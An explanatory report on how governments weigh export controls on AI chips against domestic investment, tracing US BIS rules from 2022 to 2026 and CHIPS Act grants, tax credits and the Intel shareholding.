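# Chip export controls or domestic AI investment: how governments choose between holding rivals back and building at home

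## What are chip controls and domestic AI investment, and what is each meant to do?

Governments that want their country to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can use two broad kinds of policy. A defensive policy keeps a technology from a rival. In AI, this mostly means export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to buyers in certain countries. A promotional policy builds capacity at home through research grants, subsidies and tax credits for chip factories, or computing centres open to the country's researchers. In Washington the two are called "protect" and "promote", and Emily Weinstein said in her *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that it is impossible to compete without both.

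The United States has pursued both policies since 2022, when it restricted sales of the best AI chips to China and put $52 billion into domestic chipmaking and chip research. China also uses both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Beijing adopted a plan in 2014 to lead every part of the chip industry by 2030, and it has since imposed its own export controls on goods including rare earth magnets.

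### Training a model and running it

Both policies work through compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute comes from AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions side by side. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is at bottom a long list of numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer runs the model over a vast body of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate the arithmetic with a standard rule:

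C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, C is 8.4 × 10²³. A chip that sustained a million billion operations a second would take almost 27 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips wired together would take about a day.

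Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic per answer than training does, but answering many users takes a lot in total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI served around a billion people in 2025 and split its compute about evenly between serving them and research. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power, OpenAI's estimated fleet grew from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Even within research, the run that produces the final model takes a minority of the compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and experiments use much of the rest. A laboratory short of chips can therefore train a smaller model, try fewer ideas or turn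 customers away, so a shortage need not show up first as a worse model.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, the American company whose chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to be made. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. It forms the circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Chinese factories cannot buy these machines. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that they instead expose each wafer several times with older deep ultraviolet machines, which spoils many chips and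 raises the cost of the rest.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside it and supplies data quickly. Three firms make most of the world's HBM. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package. In 2025, memory and packaging limited AI chip output far more than processor production did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. In such a market, a control on memory can restrict a rival's AI chip output more than a control on processors, and a subsidised processor factory adds few AI chips unless memory and packaging capacity also grows.

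The finished chips go to data centres, where each draws around 1,000 watts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. MacroPolo, an archived research site on China's economy, names the leading companies in design software and packaging, and Chan and the Congressional Research Service name most of the Chinese firms.

| Step | Leading firms | Chinese firms |
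|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys (US) | Huawei, developing its own |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Yuliangsheng, with an older type in testing |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, NAURA |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of advanced output | SMIC, Hua Hong |
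| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, developing its own |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET |
| Data centres | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave (US) | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei |

### What a licence is, and how US rules reach Taiwan

An export licence is a government document that permits one specific export transaction. About 95% of American goods don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. To find out whether an item needs a licence, an exporter looks it up on a control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including Huawei, that can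 receive US goods and technology only under a licence.

Where the rules require a licence, officials decide whether to grant it, and their guidance matters as much as the list. An application will nearly always fail under a "presumption of denial" but may succeed under "case-by-case review". In January 2026 BIS moved Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip from the first treatment to the second, which made sales possible, though they still required a licence.

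Most of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, so US export controls also cover some chips made abroad. They do this mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out. Suppose a Chinese company orders an AI chip from a factory in Taiwan, with no Americans involved in the deal. The factory tests its wafers on a machine derived from specified American technology, and the regulation counts testing equipment as essential to production. The chip therefore falls under US rules if it belongs to the controlled class and the seller knows it is going to China. The same holds if the buyer is headquartered in China but wants the chip for a data centre elsewhere. The rule covers nearly all advanced chips because, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict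 China's Ability to Purchase*, all high-end chips have some connection to the United States.

Under a separate test, a foreign product may be exempt if controlled American content makes up less than a set share of it, typically between 10% and 25%. Washington also relies on its allies to restrict sales of some chipmaking machines. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling EUV equipment to China, and Japan has required licences for 23 types of technology since 2023, but each government decides for itself what to approve.

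### What supporters expect to follow

Supporters of controls argue that if the United States refuses licences, fewer and weaker AI chips reach the rival. If it also withholds chipmaking machines, they argue, the rival cannot soon replace those chips with its own. They expect this to leave the rival's developers with less compute, so that their best models are weaker than the American ones or come out later.

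Barath Harithas argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a rival country needs only one laboratory with enough chips to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. National chip totals don't show whether a country has such a laboratory. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, but judged that China could probably still assemble a cluster of 100,000, as many as the largest American training runs used when he wrote. He argues that the controls will constrain China later, when a single model takes millions of chips and China can't gather enough by combining smuggled, downgraded and domestically made ones.

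Mertens and colleagues estimated how much a language model's performance depends on its training compute. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, technique mattered much more, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. A country left short of chips by export controls should therefore struggle to match the best current model, but it can reach an older standard with a small fraction of the chips that the first developers used. The compute figures cover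 only the training of the released model, not the experiments behind it or the compute it uses to answer questions.

Domestic AI investment uses public money to pay for research or lower the cost of a factory. Private firms are meant to add their own money, giving the country more research and compute, which its developers use to build stronger models. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the Biden administration wanted to "crowd in" private capital, not replace it. The Council on Competitiveness' *Revolution in the Technology Landscape* credits the first $32.54 billion of US chip grants with attracting private capital by lowering the financial risk of large projects.

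It is doubtful that public money draws in private money. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than twelve times the $52 billion of the CHIPS Act. A subsidy adds nothing if it funds something these firms would have built anyway. Chan would direct public effort to what private firms leave undone: electricity supply, models that anyone may download, and compute for university researchers whose work has no quick commercial payoff.

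Research also spreads to other countries. Mertens and colleagues estimate that techniques shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period they studied, regardless of who funded them. A government that funds published research may therefore improve its own AI considerably without widening its lead over other countries at all.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

For a long time, American officials tried to maintain a lead of roughly fixed size over China. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2002 that export agencies had a stated practice of keeping China two generations behind the state of the art in chipmaking, although no regulation spelled this out. Under a limit like this, officials can allow exports of older equipment as the leading factories advance.

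Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the old policy in a speech at a Special Competitive Studies Project technology summit on 16 September 2022. He called it a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited the strategic environment. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also said that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that controls could do more than prevent a sale, and might over time wear down an adversary's forces.

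BIS issued its broad controls on chips for China the following month. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) contrasts them with earlier practice, under which Washington withheld an item if it was likely to serve a military purpose or if the sale would erode an American advantage. In CSIS's interpretation, the new aim was to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" Chinese development. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. The change matters because a fixed limit widens the gap every year as technology advances, and officials have no point at which they could declare the gap wide enough.

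In his speech, Sullivan listed protecting technology as the third of four pillars, after investing in science and recruiting talent and before alliances. In October 2024 he said that returning to the Cold War's near-absence of trade would be a mistake, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade* (2024). Since then, policy has moved part of the way back toward something like the sliding scale. The Trump administration has approved the H200 for China but held back Nvidia's newer Blackwell flagships, which in effect keeps Chinese buyers about a generation behind.

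### Four goals that people confuse

In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that Washington needs "a clear definition of success". Arguments about chips often lack one, because "winning" can mean at least four different things.

One aim of chip controls is to slow a rival's military. In principle, licensing rules could target the armed forces and their suppliers while letting ordinary trade continue. American officials say this is difficult with China because its policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology to military use, makes it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones.

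Slowing the rival's AI industry is a much larger task, since every chip matters, including those used to recommend products on a shopping site. Success is usually measured by the gap between the two countries' best models. But Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most powerful model than about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and China could do well at that with models some months behind.

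Protecting the market for American chips is a commercial aim, and people who share it disagree about whether to lift export controls. Some want Washington to lift them so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American chips. Others point out that the controls already protect Nvidia from competition, because they stop Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC. The Congressional Research Service records both views.

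The final goal, welfare at home, doesn't depend on outdoing a rival. A better medicine or a cheaper chip is worth as much to an American whether or not people in China have it too. Promotional policy serves this goal most directly, and controls can work against it. Rakesh Kumar warned in Fortune (2022) that losing Chinese sales would cut American chip companies' research spending, whether the controls were meant to hold back China's chip industry or to keep chips from its military.

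The same decision can look good or bad depending on the goal. H200 sales to China bring revenue to Nvidia and 25% of the proceeds to the US government, but they would also give Chinese laboratories more compute. Whether the chips would help China's military depends on who buys them, and the buyers BIS approved include Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government itself has tied to China's armed forces. BIS defended the policy on narrower grounds, arguing that the exports would not take capacity away from the United States or help China make advanced chips. In November 2026, an estimated 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong awaiting approval from Beijing, which rations imports partly to keep customers for Huawei.

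## What have US chip controls restricted since 2022?

The H200 licences are an exception to rules that BIS has rewritten many times since October 2022, usually to close a gap in the previous version. The first rule limited how powerful a chip anyone could send to China without a licence. Later rules covered memory, more kinds of chipmaking machine, Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and, in November 2026, foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Washington has also eased some controls. It allowed the H20 and the H200 after first blocking them, and it dropped a worldwide licensing rule days before companies had to comply with it.

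### October 2022: powerful chips with fast connections

Until October 2022, the US controlled chip sales to China mainly buyer by buyer, through the Entity List. A Chinese company that wasn't on the list could buy Nvidia's best chips, and American officials had little way of knowing who used them afterwards. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to any buyer in China. BIS (2023) argued that the change was needed because advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with ordinary trade.

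A chip needed a licence if its processing speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed mattered because a large training run splits a model across thousands of chips, which must constantly swap results. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits.

A designer could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the connection without slowing the processor. Nvidia did this with the H800, a chip made for China that did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

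The October 2022 rule was also meant to keep China from making substitutes. Chinese factories that made processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, or comparably advanced memory, could no longer get American machines without a licence. Americans needed a licence to help these factories, even as employees.

### October 2023: total processing performance

BIS closed the H800 gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and judging chips on their processing power. It called the new measure total processing performance, or TPP:

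TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score either way. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the speed for ordinary ("dense") data, which is half the figure Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

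For the H100, which performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, MacTOPS is 989.5:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion such operations a second:

TPP = 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368

The main threshold is 4,800. The H100 and H200 are 3.3 times over it, and the H20 is at about half.

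| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Companies could also have got around a limit on TPP alone by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones, so BIS added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more.

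The next tier down covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could send these to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Gaming chips are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

The H20 falls just below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold, and its chip area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Neither measure includes memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to write each word of an answer, so memory speed often limits how quickly it can serve users. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference.

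BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it feared diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden user. It would presume approval for most buyers in those countries, but denial for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company wanted to put the chips.

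### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, machines and hidden customers

The 2023 thresholds applied to finished processors, so Huawei and other Chinese designers could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and pair it with their own processors. In December 2024 BIS began to require licences to send China HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory, which covered every type then in production.

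On the same day, BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of design and production software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese makers of chipmaking tools. BIS extended American jurisdiction over machines built in other countries, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. These measures targeted the inputs to Chinese-made AI chips, as well as the chips that China imports.

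A factory can also break the rules without knowing it if a customer hides who will get the chips. TSMC made processors that ended up in Huawei's products after another company ordered them. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that any advanced processor is a controlled AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be one. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

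### The AI Diffusion rule and its withdrawal

By the end of 2024, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China and to some countries where BIS suspected diversion, but not to most of the world. A buyer in an uncontrolled country could order thousands of chips and pass them on to a controlled one. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to close this gap with the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence for these chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups.

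Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could import nearly as many chips as they liked. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Most other countries could each import 790 million TPP of chips up to the end of 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s, half as many as in the largest American training clusters of the time. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards this limit, and companies that met strict security conditions could exceed it. The rule also put the parameters of the most capable unpublished AI models under export control for the first time.

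Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. Until then, exporters had to work out which of its provisions restated older requirements that still applied.

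### The H20: blocked, released and taxed

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to send the H20 to China. BIS can do this for a single product without publishing a new rule, so the 2023 thresholds did not change. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

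In July the administration reversed course and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August it disclosed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales in return. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

The arrangement was unusual because export controls normally depend on how dangerous a sale would be, and a share of the revenue doesn't make a chip any less useful to a military laboratory. Unless the H20 was already safe enough to sell without the payment, the government accepted a security risk in return for money.

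### The H200: licences without deliveries

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal by allowing case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set these limits with particular products in mind. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,920, is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is far above it.

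To have its application reviewed on these terms, an exporter had to certify several things:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The exports would not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users.
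- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States would test chips from each shipment there, to confirm that they matched their stated specifications.
- The buyer would not put the chips to military use, and would screen its own customers so that forbidden users couldn't reach the chips remotely.

The new policy applied only to chips exported from the United States. Since the H200 comes from Taiwan, Nvidia had to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), this detour let the government collect a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on chips entering the country avoids that problem. The conditions in the BIS rule concern supply, testing and security, and do not include the tariff.

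BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Companies sought permission to export over 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. If these were nearly all H200s, they would have given their buyers about half as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under the 50% cap, delivering them all would have required American customers to take about 1.76 million of the same products.

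The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to China's military, and together they account for 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this share cast doubt on whether Commerce had done any serious security review. He spoke of chips "shipped" to these companies, but the committee's figures are for approvals, and far fewer chips arrived.

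In May, Reuters reported that no H200s had been delivered. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity trivial, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries then picked up, and Reuters later learned that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

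At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion in revenue would represent 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number licensed. That fits the reports of 10,000 chips for each of several companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Either the estimate is much too high or Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of those sales.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its forecast included no revenue from them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had not withdrawn the January policy, so American exporters could still apply for licences, but Nvidia, the main seller, had stopped using the licences it had.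 Deliveries are therefore a better measure of the H200 decision's effect than approvals.

### Chinese companies outside China

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion rule's worldwide licensing system, exporters began to ask whether they still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, but the Diffusion rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the worldwide system. A company could therefore argue that the requirement no longer applied to those chips.

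On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it was older than the Diffusion rule. The guidance created no new restriction, but exporters could no longer argue, as they could have for the previous year, that the requirement did not apply. BIS did not require legitimate data-centre operators to switch off chips they already had.

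A Chinese company could still rent chips that it could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that offering computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results. BIS took this view before large AI models existed, when few people considered rented processors a national security matter.

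In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to bring remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send or transfer advanced chips anywhere abroad if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not make renting access to chips an export in itself.

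In H200s, the limit is small:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer its Chinese customers up to 757 H200s or 333 of Nvidia's B200s without a licence. A cluster of 100,000 H200s is more than 130 times the H200 limit. Running at 40% of their top speed, 757 H200s could still train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in about a month.

Operators can't avoid the limit just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as one system. But unlinked sites each have their own allowance, so a Chinese company might rent from several. It would struggle to train a single large model that way, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could serve users from separate sites fairly easily.

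The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content is not available. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

The same BIS rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The requirement restored part of what the Diffusion rule had attempted, but for five countries instead of most of the world, and without national allowances. An American cloud company can still build a data centre in Malaysia with few new formalities, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence.

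### Planning around rules that change

A chip takes months to make, so Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity and memory before it knows whether a licence will come or last. It guessed wrong on the H20 and took a charge, and it was more cautious with the H200. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported in August that Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China even as the first chips shipped. The $2.4 billion that followed came on top of that forecast. A supplier that plans for no sales has little reason to set aside production for them, so a licence that may not last is worth less to American industry than the number of licensed chips implies.

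Data centres are more exposed because their owners need years to recover the cost. An operator that built for Chinese customers in 2025 could cite two BIS opinions that renting was lawful, but it now has three months to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the November rule about the legal status of some earlier arrangements, so operators may face questions about past conduct. Some companies will respond by refusing lawful business. Firms warned BIS of this in their comments on the October 2022 rule, which they found so complex that small exporters would give up legitimate sales to be safe.

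Changing US rules also make it hard for governments to plan. Singapore faced no licence requirement for most AI chip purchases before 2025. The Diffusion rule gave it a national allowance in January of that year, but the allowance disappeared in May. In November 2026, BIS imposed a licence requirement on Singapore by name, which Singapore is now reviewing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A government facing such changes can't be sure how many American chips it will be able to import by the time a new data centre opens. This matters to Washington too, because the controls depend on other governments to watch for diversion, and those governments have less reason to build up their own enforcement around American rules that may not last.

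BIS has a good argument for tightening controls without warning. It told commenters in 2023 that six months' notice of the first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment it meant to withhold. But the need for surprise doesn't explain why the government blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, or why the Diffusion rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after officials had abandoned it.

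The reversals concerned which finished chips could go to China and which other countries needed licences. None loosened the restrictions on HBM or chipmaking machines. Chinese chip manufacturers could therefore predict American policy better than Chinese cloud companies could, and had good reason to expect that the machines would stay restricted.

BIS may still change the limit on rented chips. It issued the November measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but can be revised, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider challenging the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres.

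## How do governments pay for AI research, chips and computing at home?

The US Commerce Department restricts chip exports through BIS and pays companies to make chips in America through another office. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for chip research. Other governments use the same few instruments: grants, tax credits, shares in companies, public computing centres, promises to buy, and faster permits. These remove different obstacles. For example, a grant can make an expensive site worth building on, but it can't connect the site to the power grid.

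### Factory grants and a tax credit

Chip companies can build more cheaply in East Asia than in the United States, and the US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Factory grants narrow the cost gap. The company and the Commerce Department agree on milestones, such as finishing a building, installing machines or reaching a minimum output, and the department pays part of the grant each time the company proves it has reached one.

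GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a company that misses a milestone's due date loses that payment. If it misses a later "clawback" date for the whole project, the department can demand back what it has already paid. The company therefore has to raise the money first, so a grant does more to increase a factory's profits than to relieve a firm's cash shortage. The Act allows up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to go to loans and loan guarantees instead.

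By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded $31.7 billion, 89% of what it had available, to 24 companies for 49 projects. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April.

With a tax credit, officials don't choose the winners. Any company that builds a qualifying plant for chips or chipmaking machines can subtract part of the cost from its tax bill. Congress set the share at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025. For a large plant, the credit can be worth much more than a grant. Samsung planned to spend $37 billion in Texas and won a grant of about $4.7 billion. If all of that spending qualified at the new rate, the credit would be:

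0.35 × $37 billion = $12.95 billion

The credit has no overall cap, so its cost to the Treasury rises with every qualifying plant. It covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026. On 19 November, senators from Texas and Arizona, where Samsung and TSMC have large plants, introduced a bill to extend it by five years, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants a six-year extension because choosing a site, getting permits and building take so long. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a data-centre subsidy and would let it expire.

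The two sides disagree partly about what companies would do without government help. Companies have announced over $825 billion of chip investment in 30 states since the Act passed, but that total includes whatever they would have built anyway. Commerce now asks companies applying for grants to make materials or machines whether their project would be viable in the United States without the money. GAO's list of criteria for the much larger round of chip factory grants does not include this question.

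The Trump administration thought some of the grants were too generous. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that 4% or less of a project's cost seemed "more appropriate". TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4% of project costs by promising to spend more. Neither returned any money, and Micron received another $275 million.

Some delays have little to do with money. TSMC put off production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the machines. Environmental reviews can also take time, and in 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised factories from them.

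### Shares instead of grants

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's grants into a shareholding. Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each:

433.3 million × $20.47 = $8.87 billion

The US government paid for its Intel shares with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that the company had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the armed forces with advanced chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its own chipmaking business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling that business.

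In return, Commerce dropped the milestones, and Intel no longer has to report progress on them. GAO found that under the new terms Intel's six projects would count as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. Intel has received 60% of the $13.1 billion that the programme had paid out by April 2026, so most of that money no longer depends on completing factories.

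Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes court documents showing how hard the Commerce Department pushed. A department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes recorded that the terms were not attractive as they stood, but the directors approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder is suing the board and the department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

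Government shareholding suits a company that can't raise money elsewhere, and it gives taxpayers part of any gain. It does less to offset high building costs, because a government that pays a fair price for its shares gives the company no subsidy, and an American factory still costs more than one in Taiwan. The US Commerce Department has nevertheless asked for shares in several newer awards. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government equity worth $277 million in exchange for $277 million in funding.

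### Research grants and public computers

Companies spend too little on research when competitors can copy the results, so governments pay for some of it. The Biden administration gave $7.4 billion of the CHIPS Act's research money to Natcast, a non-profit that planned shared laboratories where companies and universities could develop and test new chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration declared that its predecessor had set up Natcast illegally, and cancelled the award. It also cancelled or paused grants for advanced packaging, although packaging was one of the two steps that limited AI chip output that year. By GAO's count, the Commerce Department has cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards and spent only $507 million of the Act's $11 billion in research money.

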